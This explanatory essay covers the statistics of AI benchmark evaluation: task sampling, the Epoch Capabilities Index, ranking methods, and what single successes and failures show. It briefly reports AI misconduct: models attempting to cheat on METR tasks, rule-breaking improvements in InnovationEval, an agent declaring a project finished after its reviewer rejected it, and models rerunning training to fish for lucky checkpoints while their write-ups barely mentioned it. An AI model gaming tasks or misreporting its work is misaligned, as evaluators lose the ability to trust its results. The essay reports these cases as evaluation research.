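| Tasks and runs | ρ = 0.30 | ρ = 0.74 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 tasks, 1 run each | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 100 tasks, 4 runs each | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| 20 tasks, 20 runs each | 6.5 | 9.7 |

If new tasks cost nothing, evaluators should run each task once and spend the whole budget on more tasks. But writing and checking a good task is often expensive. Zhou and colleagues calculate that the most precise design uses

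√((1 − ρ)/ρ × cost of a task / cost of a run)

runs per task. On their benchmark, repeats begin to pay when a new problem costs more than about 3.5 runs, and five runs are best when it costs about 88. Precision changes slowly around the best number, so a rough estimate of the costs is enough. Two or three runs also let evaluators estimate ρ, which a single run can't show.

### When the chosen tasks are the whole interest

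Sometimes evaluators don't need to generalise beyond the tasks in the test. Wang's examples are a driving-theory exam with a published list of questions and a set of important unsolved problems. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) adds a third, reporting performance on a fixed, published benchmark. In these cases, a repeat evaluation would use the same tasks, so evaluators should leave task sampling out of the uncertainty estimate and include only the noise from runs and, if it can vary, the set-up.

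*New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the benchmark's own questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider range of similar questions. The usual standard error is too wide for benchmark accuracy. In NIST's analysis of a difficult science test, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

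Evaluators who run 99 problems five times may treat the results as 495 independent attempts, a common shortcut. Zhou and colleagues found that, for a typical model in their study, this made the uncertainty interval about half as wide as it should be for performance on new problems and twice as wide as it should be for performance on the same 99.

Forecasting a published score means forecasting performance on a fixed benchmark. If the forecasters in the opening example wanted to predict the average score that other teams would get on the same tasks, the noise would be √(2² + 3²), or 3.6 points, instead of 5. The update weight would be 0.66, and the estimate would move to 47.9% instead of 46%. Their prior would also have to describe the score on those particular tasks, including uncertainty about how hard the tasks are.

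When an evaluator runs a random subset of a fixed benchmark to predict the full result, only part of the usual sampling error applies. If the subset contains n of the N tasks, the standard error is multiplied by √(1 − n/N). A score of 50% on 100 of 500 tasks has a standard error of 4.5 points as a prediction of the full run, compared with 5 points as an estimate for the wider population of tasks. For the same score on 400 of the 500 tasks, the standard errors are 1.1 and 2.5 points.

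## Rating AI models from many benchmarks together

A model with one surprising score usually has scores on other benchmarks too. Averaging them doesn't work well, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and few models have been tested on the same set. Item response theory avoids this problem by estimating the ability of every test taker and the difficulty of every test together. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this method to AI models, and its formulas show how much one new score should change a model's overall estimate.

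### Item response theory

Educational testers developed item response theory to compare students who sat different exams. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, each student has an ability and each question has a difficulty. The chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between the two, through the same logistic curve that Elo applies to the difference between two players' ratings. A common extension also gives each question a slope, because some questions separate strong students from weak ones more sharply than others.

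The method needs benchmarks that some of the same models have taken. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 73% on the first and 27% on the second, which puts its ability 10 points above the first benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the second's. Model B took only the second benchmark and scored 50%, so its ability equals that benchmark's difficulty and is 10 points above A's ability. We can then predict that B would score 88% on the first benchmark. Real scores are noisy and never fit together this neatly, so a computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole table.

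If every AI model answers the same questions, the Rasch model ranks them by how many they got right, as a simple average would. The method is most useful when many results are missing.

Ratings from head-to-head contests between models can also be fitted jointly. On the website Chatbot Arena, people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The site first updated Elo ratings after every vote, then switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the same curve for win probabilities but chooses the ratings that make the entire record of votes most probable. One reason to switch is that running Elo ratings depend on the order of the votes and favour recent wins, which serves no purpose when the models have not changed. Suppose two models start at 1000, K is 32, and each wins once. Under Elo, whichever wins second ends up 3 points ahead, while Bradley–Terry rates them equal because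 their records are identical.

### How the index works

The ECI treats a whole benchmark as one test item. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score is

μ = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. A model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 on WeirdML.

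Observed scores scatter around μ with a standard deviation of

2σ√(μ(1 − μ))

Each benchmark has its own noise level, σ, which is the standard deviation of scores when the expected score is 50%. Scores follow a Beta distribution, which keeps them between 0 and 1. Its parameters are μk and (1 − μ)k, where μ is the expected score and k = (1 − 4σ²)/(4σ²). With σ = 0.1, k is 24, and scores for a model expected to get 50% follow Beta(12,12).

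Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties, slopes and noise levels together. The priors on capability and difficulty are flat over a very wide range, and the calculation does not use a model's developer, release date or training compute. A strong predecessor therefore does not raise a new model's estimated capability. Because the published number reflects only the test results, readers can combine it with their own prior.

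A model enters the index once it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%, and then all its scores count. The scale is arbitrary, with Epoch AI setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two therefore have no margin of error, and every other model's 90% interval is for its position relative to them.

### What changed in 2026

In November 2026, Epoch AI replaced the statistical method behind its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with the Bayesian one introduced in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026). The old method found a single best-fitting set of values and measured uncertainty by refitting the index to resampled data. The new one generates 4,000 complete sets of plausible values. A model's ECI is its average capability across these sets, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

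The share of sets in which one model is ahead of another is the probability that it is more capable. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The old method couldn't provide such probabilities. The scores of models stronger than GPT-4 changed by only about one point on average.

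Scores can also change without a new method. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, each new result can slightly alter the estimates for models whose own data stayed the same, because Epoch fits all the estimates together. GPT-6 Astra had an ECI of 166 in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and 169 by the time of the November newsletter. Anyone comparing a new model's score with an old forecast should therefore recalculate the forecast on the current version of the scale.

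### What one new score is worth

To find how precisely a score locates capability, divide the noise in the score by the number of percentage points that one index point adds to it. The result is

error in capability = 2σ / (α√(μ(1 − μ)))

At an expected score of 50%, this simplifies to 4σ/α. The table uses an illustrative σ of 0.1, or 10 percentage points, for both benchmarks, which is also the centre of Epoch AI's prior for the noise of a typical benchmark. The conversion to months is based on Epoch AI's finding that the most capable models' index scores have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

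| Expected score | Error with ARC-AGI's slope | Error with WeirdML's slope |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 points (1.6 months) | 5.0 points (4.3 months) |
| 80% | 2.4 points (2.0 months) | 6.3 points (5.4 months) |
| 95% | 4.4 points (3.7 months) | 11.5 points (9.8 months) |

A single WeirdML score in the middle of the range can therefore place a model only to within about four months of frontier progress. This margin depends on the pace of progress. Before reasoning models, the frontier rose by 6 points a year, so an error of 1.9 points equaled almost four months of progress.

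Suppose a model's existing scores determine its capability to within ±1.7 points, about the uncertainty of GPT-5.6 Sol's score under the older method. That estimate implies a score of 50% on a new benchmark, but the model scores 70%.

1. With ARC-AGI's slope, a score of 70% points to a capability 4.0 points above the current estimate. The update weight is 1.7²/(1.7² + 1.9²), or 0.44, so the estimate rises by 1.8 points.
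2. With WeirdML's slope, the same score points to a capability 10.6 points higher. The update weight is only 0.10, and the estimate rises by 1.1 points.

A surprise of 20 percentage points on one benchmark therefore shifts the estimate by one to two months of progress. The benchmark with the shallower slope implies a much larger jump but shifts the estimate less.

The noise level, σ, matters as much as the slope. Epoch AI estimates σ from the data, so a benchmark whose scores often differ from what the other benchmarks predict gets a larger σ and less influence. If σ for the ARC-AGI example were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the error would double to 3.8 points, the update weight would fall to 0.17, and the estimate would rise by only 0.7 points.

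This σ includes chance variation, but a benchmark can also disagree with the rest because its scorer is unreliable or because it measures a skill that the others miss. The index gives the benchmark less weight in both cases.

The calculation also assumes that, for a model of a given capability, errors on different benchmarks are independent. If a model is unusually good at programming for its overall level, it will probably do better than expected on all the programming benchmarks. Treating five such results as independent would move the estimate too far and make the interval too narrow. Groups of related questions cause the same problem within one benchmark.

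### Scores close to 0% or 100%

With ARC-AGI's slope, one extra index point raises an expected score of 50% by about 5.3 percentage points, but an expected score of 95% by only 1.0. The noise also shrinks, but by less, from 10 percentage points to 4.4. The error in estimated capability is therefore 2.3 times as large at 95% as at 50%, and by symmetry the same is true at 5%. The toy version of the index in *a benchmark is a sensor* gave a ratio of about five because it kept the noise constant.

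A Beta distribution with these parameters can't handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI replaces them with 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that this choice affects the results. For example, using the formulas with ARC-AGI's slope and σ = 0.1, a perfect score entered as 99.9% fits best with a capability about 21 points above the benchmark's difficulty. Entered as 99.99%, the same score fits best with a capability about 23 points above. That 2-point difference equals about two months of progress, although the model's answers are the same. Scores on other benchmarks reduce the effect, but a model that has nearly saturated many benchmarks has fewer informative scores to reduce it.

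### A record score and a flat prior

Claude Fable 5.2 set a record in November 2026 with an ECI of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's trend, based on data from before September, implied a score of about 168 for a new frontier model at that time, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174. If the trend still held, a new frontier model would reach the top of that range only about one time in twenty.

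The index uses a flat prior, so the trend doesn't affect its estimate of 174. A reader can account for the trend by using it as the prior instead. If we treat the prediction interval as symmetric, its width corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.9 points. Part of that is error in measuring each model, which we can again put at ± 1.7. Subtracting the variances leaves ± 2.4 for how much true capabilities vary around the trend. The update weight is then 2.4²/2.9², or roughly two thirds, and the estimate for Fable 5.2 is about 172.

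This calculation assumes the trend fairly describes what to expect. Someone who thought AI was already speeding up its own development would start from a higher prior and end up closer to 174. Bogaart and colleagues mention that possibility but caution that Fable 5.2's score is "just one data point".

### Does the rating method matter?

Hariri and colleagues compared 72 other ways to turn results into a ranking, including item response models, Bradley–Terry, voting rules, and sequential rating systems such as Elo and TrueSkill. They used the data described earlier from four mathematics contests, with 20 models and 80 attempts per question. Their reference ranking ordered the models by average accuracy over all 80 attempts.

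Kendall's τ measures the agreement between two rankings, and is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.80 means two rankings disagree about one pair of models in ten. In each contest, when the methods had all 80 attempts, their average τ with the reference ranking was between 0.93 and 0.95, and between 19 and 34 methods reproduced the reference exactly. The largest differences came from a few voting rules and from methods that give harder questions more weight.

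With one attempt per question, the choice of method mattered less than the shortage of data. The best method's τ was between 0.78 and 0.86 on the individual contests. On the hardest contest, HMMT'25, 21 methods tied for the best τ at 0.79, so each ranked about 20 of the 190 pairs of models in the wrong order. Pooling the four contests raised the best τ to 0.865, which reduced the number of wrong pairs to about 13.

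A method can give stable rankings without giving accurate ones. On the pooled data, a voting method called Nanson's rule was the most stable. Its rankings from one attempt had an agreement of 0.89 with its own ranking from 80 attempts, but its agreement with the reference ranking was only 0.81.

The 16–52% reduction mentioned earlier, for the prior made from one greedy (non-random) answer per question, is in the standard deviation of the agreement between rankings, so the variance fell by 29–77%. Average agreement rose by 0.008 to 0.049 on three contests but fell by 0.022 on HMMT'25, where greedy and ordinary answers ranked the models most differently. On the pooled data, the prior lowered agreement from 0.865 to 0.786. Hariri and colleagues recommend checking on a small sample that the two kinds of answer agree before using such a prior.

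These results apply to tables in which every model answered every question. In Chatbot Arena, people compare only some pairs of models and new models keep being added, so a method has to rely more on indirect comparisons. The results also measure only how well one attempt predicts 80 attempts at the same questions, so they leave out the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

### One number or several

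Like a chess rating, the ECI is a single number, so it doesn't show whether a model is better at some skills than others. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, Epoch AI concedes that capturing capability in a single number is "over-simplified", but defends the method as practical because it needs no new evaluations and produces a plausible ranking. According to the FAQ, highly specialised models may get a low ECI despite being very capable in their own field.

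The models at the top of the ranking have uneven skills. GPT-6 Astra had an ECI of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 164 when Epoch AI calculated separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. Lee reports that Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, three points behind Fable 5.1. A software company that chose by overall score would have picked the model that was weaker at software engineering.

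Separate indices are easy to understand, but each one uses fewer benchmarks, so it is less precise. Someone also has to decide in advance which benchmarks belong together. The alternative is to infer the skills from the data. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) rates each test taker on four abilities and includes groups of people alongside the models. A single scale cannot fit the results of both people and models, because most people get nearly perfect scores on abstract puzzles like ARC-AGI but do little better than chance on the difficult science questions of GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern.

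In the four-axis model, the expected score is

g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)))

Each *θ* is one of a test taker's four abilities, and the matching *a* is how much the benchmark draws on that ability. *d* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *g* is the score from guessing, such as 25% when each question has four options. The researchers named the abilities after the benchmarks most closely associated with them: fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long practical tasks), and "legacy QA" (older question-answering tests).

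Four axes allow a more informative comparison than one. The best models are probably ahead of every human group on the scientific axis, but human experts still lead on fluid intelligence. The four-axis model also predicted held-out scores much better than a single scale did. Some of that improvement comes from the human results, which a single scale fits especially badly, so the improvement doesn't show that four axes help as much when comparing models only with each other.

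The four abilities are hard to estimate because only 6% of the possible combinations of test taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test taker has about six scores. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the calculation found different axes. The researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as average people at every skill, and that new releases usually improve on their predecessors. Even then, four of the ten runs reached a second solution, which gave different results for the human groups and 18 older or smaller models but the same results for the best models. Estimates for recent models on the legacy QA axis come from the assumptions, because nobody has run the legacy QA benchmarks on those models.

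With four axes, a surprising score also becomes harder to interpret. If a benchmark draws equally on two skills, a high score shows that their sum is high, but other benchmarks are needed to tell which skill is responsible. A forecaster with only one surprising result can raise the estimate of each skill in proportion to how much the benchmark draws on it and how uncertain the estimate was beforehand. After a surprise on SWE-bench Pro, for instance, most of the update should go to agentic coding and a little to mathematics.

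Neither approach gives the points a meaning outside the tests. Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* objects that the size of these intervals depends on modelling assumptions, as it does for IQ. It also argues that benchmarks depend partly on the models of their time. If so, a shared flaw in measurement could explain the faster progress since 2024 in both the ECI and METR's time horizons, and the two trends would not independently confirm each other.

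Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A record ECI score is good evidence that a model will do well on other benchmarks, but forecasting its usefulness at work requires a separate estimate of how closely ECI scores are related to that usefulness.

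## What one success and one failure each show

Some of the results that attract the most attention are single events, such as a model solving a famous open problem or failing at a long research project, with no percentage to compare with a forecast. People often argue that one success proves a capability, because nobody solves a really hard problem by accident, but that one failure proves little, because it can have many causes. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* lists random variation in the answer, ambiguous wording and a scorer that misreads the answer as possible causes of failure on a single test question.

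Whether the argument holds depends on how often capable and incapable models succeed. Suppose a capable model solves a certain kind of task half the time, and an incapable one solves it by luck 2% of the time. A success is then 25 times as likely from a capable model, so it multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 25. A capable model fails 50% of the time and an incapable one 98%, so a failure multiplies the odds by 0.51. An evaluator who starts with a 10% probability that the model is capable, or odds of 1 to 9, moves to 74% after a success and to 5% after a failure.

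If the attempts are independent, though, five failures multiply the odds by about 1/29, which is slightly more than enough to cancel one success. An evaluator who sees one success in six attempts therefore ends up with almost the same odds as before. A rate of one in six fits neither 50% nor 2% well, so the model's true success rate probably lies somewhere in between.

The strength of a success as evidence of capability depends mostly on how rarely an incapable model succeeds. If a capable model succeeds 50% of the time and an incapable one succeeds 20% of the time through luck or a shortcut, a success multiplies the odds that the model is capable by only 2.5. Shortcuts are a practical concern, since METR's time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat.

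| Question | Success rate if yes | Success rate if no | One success multiplies the odds by | One failure multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the model do the task at all? | 50% | 2% | 25 | 0.51 |
| The same, but a shortcut often works | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 0.63 |
| Does the model do the task reliably? | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 0.10 |

In the last row, one failure is stronger evidence than one success, which is the reverse of the usual argument. A reliable model almost never fails, so one failure is strong evidence against reliability. One success is only weak evidence of reliability, because an unreliable model would also succeed half the time.

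### Can it, does it, and would it with help?

People who argue about a single result are often asking different questions. One person wants to know whether the model can ever do the task, another whether it can do it reliably, and a third whether it would succeed with better elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can.

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin define capability as reliable success when a model "tries" to do a task, so one lucky success isn't enough to show it. A capable model can also fail under this definition, because a badly prompted model may not have been trying to do the task in the relevant sense.

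*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) draws a similar line using only the probability that a model solves a given task. Below a tiny threshold, success is practically impossible. Above a second, much higher threshold, the model has a stable capability, and the paper separates this from "lucky guesses". One success is good evidence that a task is above the lower threshold and weak evidence that it is above the upper one. (Pass@k and pass^k measure the same difference over repeated attempts.)

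A company that wants an agent to process payments without supervision needs reliability, so it should take a single failure seriously. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can ever break into a secure network should give more weight to a single success.

### When a failure hides an ability

Psychologists dealt with the elicitation problem long before AI researchers did. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies their distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats without support than at one in which it rests on a surface. They seem to expect unsupported objects to fall, and may drop their toys because of poor motor control.

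Removing a constraint can also confirm a failure. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, possibly because of their vocal tracts. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. This is much better evidence of a missing ability than chimpanzees' failure to speak.

The same reasoning limits how much evaluators can learn from repeated failures. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the set-up hides the ability, so that even a capable model succeeds only 2% of the time. Five failures then multiply the odds that the model is capable by 0.32, instead of the 1/29 that would apply if the set-up did not hide the ability. Further failures in the same set-up cannot lower that factor below 0.30. Five failures in each of two set-ups, each with its own 30% chance of hiding the ability, multiply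 the odds by about 0.1. After a few failures, evaluators therefore learn more by changing the set-up than by repeating the same test.

Test set-ups do hide abilities this large. GPT-5.6 Sol's poor score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games surprised OpenAI because the model had already beaten other games, including Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen. The two changes to the scaffold's memory that nearly tripled the score also cut the tokens the model wrote to a sixth, according to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026). The higher score therefore didn't come just from giving the model more time to think.

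Another failure largely recurred when researchers changed the set-up. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a study in which researchers gave agents the questions behind two unpublished AI papers and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. The authors rejected both. R&D World reports that, before the experiment, two-thirds of the surveyed coauthors had said scaffold limitations might explain a failed run. The team then repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, and saw nearly all the same kinds of failure. Some of these look more like bad judgement than missing tools. One agent declared the project finished seven hours early, just after its own reviewer had rejected the work, although it could check the remaining time and budget at any point. One rerun can't rule out that a better scaffold would help,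 but it makes poor elicitation a less likely explanation.

### Unreported attempts

The factor of 25 for a success assumes that the evaluator sees every attempt. People publish successes more readily than failures, and Mossel (2026) argues in *The Refutability Gap* that missing data on failed attempts may make language models look more capable than they are.

An incapable model that succeeds on 2% of attempts has a 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%, chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. A capable model would almost certainly succeed at least once. A reader who hears only that the model succeeded should therefore multiply the odds that it is capable by 1/0.64, or about 1.6, which raises a 10% probability to 15%. Even if there were only five attempts, the factor would be 10, compared with 25 for a success on a single attempt.

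Fifty attempts can be inexpensive. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI models work on open mathematical conjectures, and the median first attempt cost about $0.97.

Hidden attempts matter much less when lucky successes are extremely rare. If each of n attempts has a small chance q of succeeding by luck, the chance of at least one lucky success is roughly n × q. When q is one in a million, 50 hidden attempts bring that chance to only one in 20,000, so a success is still very strong evidence against luck. A reader who doesn't know how many attempts were hidden should therefore work out how many it would take to make luck a plausible explanation.

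A selection of successes, like a single success story, can't show how often a model succeeds. *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (Count Ex Machina, 2026) presents more than 15 counterexamples found with GPT Pro over 12 months, and describes them as some of the disproofs from that period. The list is good evidence that the model can find counterexamples, but not of its success rate.

Jenne and colleagues instead drew a random sample of 200 conjectures from recent mathematics papers, one per paper, and gave each to GPT-5.6 Sol. They passed the unresolved conjectures to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and then to GPT-6 Astra Pro, along with the earlier attempts.

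| Model | Conjectures attempted | Proposed counterexamples | Proposed proofs | Share resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 | 22% |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 | 18% |

The models proposed answers to 125 of the 200 conjectures, and 84% of those answers passed a review by a fresh copy of the model that wrote them. No experts checked the answers, and Jenne and colleagues warn against reading the figures as a rate of newly solved problems.

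Some correct answers were less impressive than they appeared. Some counterexamples, such as a graph with a single vertex or the trivial group, which has only one element, relied on loose wording in the conjecture. The mathematicians who posed those conjectures probably meant to exclude such cases. Of the counterexamples from the first two rounds that passed review, a model classified about 60% as "off-the-shelf" examples that any specialist would try. Several proofs followed directly from published results, and other mathematicians had already settled some of the conjectures in later papers. These successes are evidence that the models can recall and search the literature well, but weaker evidence that they can produce new mathematics.

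### The Jacobian conjecture

In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with Claude Fable 5. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches space near each point. If it is never zero, nearby points never land in the same place, so the map can be reversed locally. The conjecture was that such a map can also be reversed globally.

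Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes out the map:

F(x, y, z) = (A, B, C), where

A = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

B = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

C = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is −2 everywhere. But the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the output does not determine the input. Readers can check this by hand. For the second point, xy is −3/2, so A is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, B is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and C is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) also verifies the result in the proof checker Isabelle.

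A blind search would almost certainly have failed. For an arbitrary map of this degree, about 1,300 coefficients of the determinant would have to be zero, but the three polynomials have only 360 coefficients to adjust. Tao thinks brute force would be highly unlikely to find such an example. If each blind guess had a one-in-a-billion chance of working, even a million hidden attempts would have only a 0.1% chance of producing a success.

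Besides blind luck, another possibility is that an expert might have supplied the decisive idea and left the model to do the algebra. The success would then be much weaker evidence of what the model can do alone. According to Ramos and colleagues, the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work that led to the map. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, van den Essen (2026) writes that it was not at all clear how Alpöge had found the example, apart from the use of AI. Van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, then found a way to construct a counterexample with elementary mathematics and without AI. Uncertainty about how much the expert contributed is why Mossel wants researchers to publish the full record of prompts and answers.

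*Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026) gives more of that information for a follow-up result. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro was told that the Jacobian conjecture was false and asked whether a small counterexample to a related conjecture might exist. It constructed one with four variables without further human help. Given that example, Claude Fable 5 found one with three. The models constructed the counterexamples, but the prompt had already indicated that one was worth looking for. This success didn't test the separate skill of choosing which conjecture to attack and whether to try to prove or disprove it.

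The Jacobian result therefore shows that Claude Fable 5 can contribute to a major mathematical discovery, but not how often it would succeed on other famous problems or how much it depends on an expert's help.

### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tested whether models could match a recent advance in machine learning that they had never seen. The advance was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

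Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment. The method also slowed training. After correcting for that and excluding improvements that broke the task's rules, they put the figure at 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

How much these failures show depends on how often a capable researcher would have succeeded. SDPO is a published success, and readers never see most of the human projects that failed. If a good human team would match SDPO in one project out of ten, a failure multiplies the odds that a model is as capable as the team by about 0.9. If the team would succeed half the time, the factor is about 0.5.

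The follow-up tests provide stronger evidence. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out later and had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra did best, with a partial reimplementation of SDPO, but fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the paper. Reproducing a known method should be much easier than inventing it. If a competent research agent would succeed 90% of the time and a weaker one 30% of the time, a failure multiplies the odds that the agent is competent by 0.1/0.7, or 1/7. The tests therefore provide more evidence about the models' difficulty in carrying out research than about their ability to have new ideas.

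Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave them more chances to get a good score by luck. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention its own. Someone who read only the write-ups would have counted two successes.

A failure also goes out of date faster than a success. Claude Fable 5's failure in October is weak evidence that a model released a year later would fail too, but that later model can probably do most of what Fable 5 could.

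### Believing and acting

An evaluator of dangerous capabilities has to decide what to do as well as what to believe. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 1% chance that a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, and the model then succeeds once at a relevant test. With the factor of 25, the probability rises to 20%. The model probably still can't provide that help, but if the harm that safeguards would prevent is 20 times their cost, they are worth adding at any probability above 5%.

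The evaluator should then add the safeguards and still report 20%. Reporting a higher number to justify the decision would mislead forecasters, who need the probability for other purposes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company is "treating" the models as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. That wording fits the distinction between the decision and the probability, because a company can treat a model as highly capable without being certain that it is.

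Later failures should lower the evaluator's estimate, but how much depends on the evaluator's confidence in the elicitation set-up. If five further attempts fail and the evaluator is sure the set-up is good, the probability that the model has the ability falls from 20% to about 1%, and the safeguards no longer seem worthwhile. If there is a 30% chance that the set-up prevents the model from showing the ability, the probability falls only to about 8%, which is still above the threshold for using the safeguards.

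A model that rarely succeeds can still be dangerous if an attacker can retry and recognise a working answer. A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts counts as incapable in these calculations, but an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one working answer. For such threats, the evaluator should estimate the chance of at least one success over as many attempts as an attacker could make.

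## When a surprising score comes from a fault in the test

Noise can easily put a score 5 points above the forecast, but it almost never produces a gap of 20. When a gap is that large, either the model is much better than expected or something is wrong with the test. The simple update rule includes neither explanation, so forecasters can't use it to choose between them. They can add both as hypotheses, each with a prior probability and a prediction of the score.

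### Noise, a real jump or a fault

Suppose forecasters expect a model to score 40 ± 4, where the ± 4 combines the uncertainty in the forecast and the test, and the model scores 60. Beforehand, they gave a 90% chance to an ordinary result, 5% to a real jump, and 5% to a test fault. A real jump would scatter scores around 40 in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, while a test fault would make every score from 0 to 100 equally likely.

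| Explanation | Prior | Chance of a score of about 60 | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 90% | 0.00004% | 0.00004% | 0.03% |
| Real jump | 5% | 1.1% | 0.055% | 52% |
| Test fault | 5% | 1.0% | 0.050% | 48% |

The score effectively rules out noise, even though noise was by far the most likely explanation beforehand. The score was about equally likely under a real jump in capability and a fault in the test, so the choice between them depends almost entirely on forecasters' estimates of how common each one is.

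| Prior for a jump | Prior for a fault | Posterior for a jump | Posterior for a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 52% | 48% |
| 15% | 5% | 77% | 23% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 82% |
| 5% | 2% | 73% | 27% |
| 5% | 30% | 15% | 85% |

If the jump is real, the model's capability is probably about 59%. If the test is faulty, the score carries no information and the estimate stays at 40%. Forecasters should therefore expect the truth to be near 40% or 59%, rather than near the average of about 50%, and should check whether the test is faulty.

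The balance also shifts with the size of the surprise. The next table keeps both priors at 5%.

| Score | Noise | Real jump | Test fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| 50 | 72% | 19% | 9% |
| 60 | 0% | 52% | 48% |
| 70 | 0% | 26% | 74% |
| 80 | 0% | 7% | 93% |

These figures depend on the assumed curves. Very large jumps would be more plausible if their distribution had thick tails, as in the discussion of extreme upsets in chess. If real jumps were always upward, the chance of a jump at a score of 60 would be 69% instead of 52%. The flat curve for faults also makes large errors too likely, since many real faults move a score by only a point or two. The 5% should therefore cover only faults big enough to matter.

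### Faults that raise scores

SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from public software projects, so the original fixes are online and can end up in a model's training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test for such leaks in which GPT-5 questioned three models from different developers about the tasks. All three could reproduce original fixes or specific wording from some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the task description didn't explicitly ask for, and in its reasoning the model recalled that parameter from a later version of the software.

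On a benchmark of 500 tasks, 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points. The record had risen by only 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%, so leaks on that scale could produce a record by themselves, but not a surprise of 20 points.

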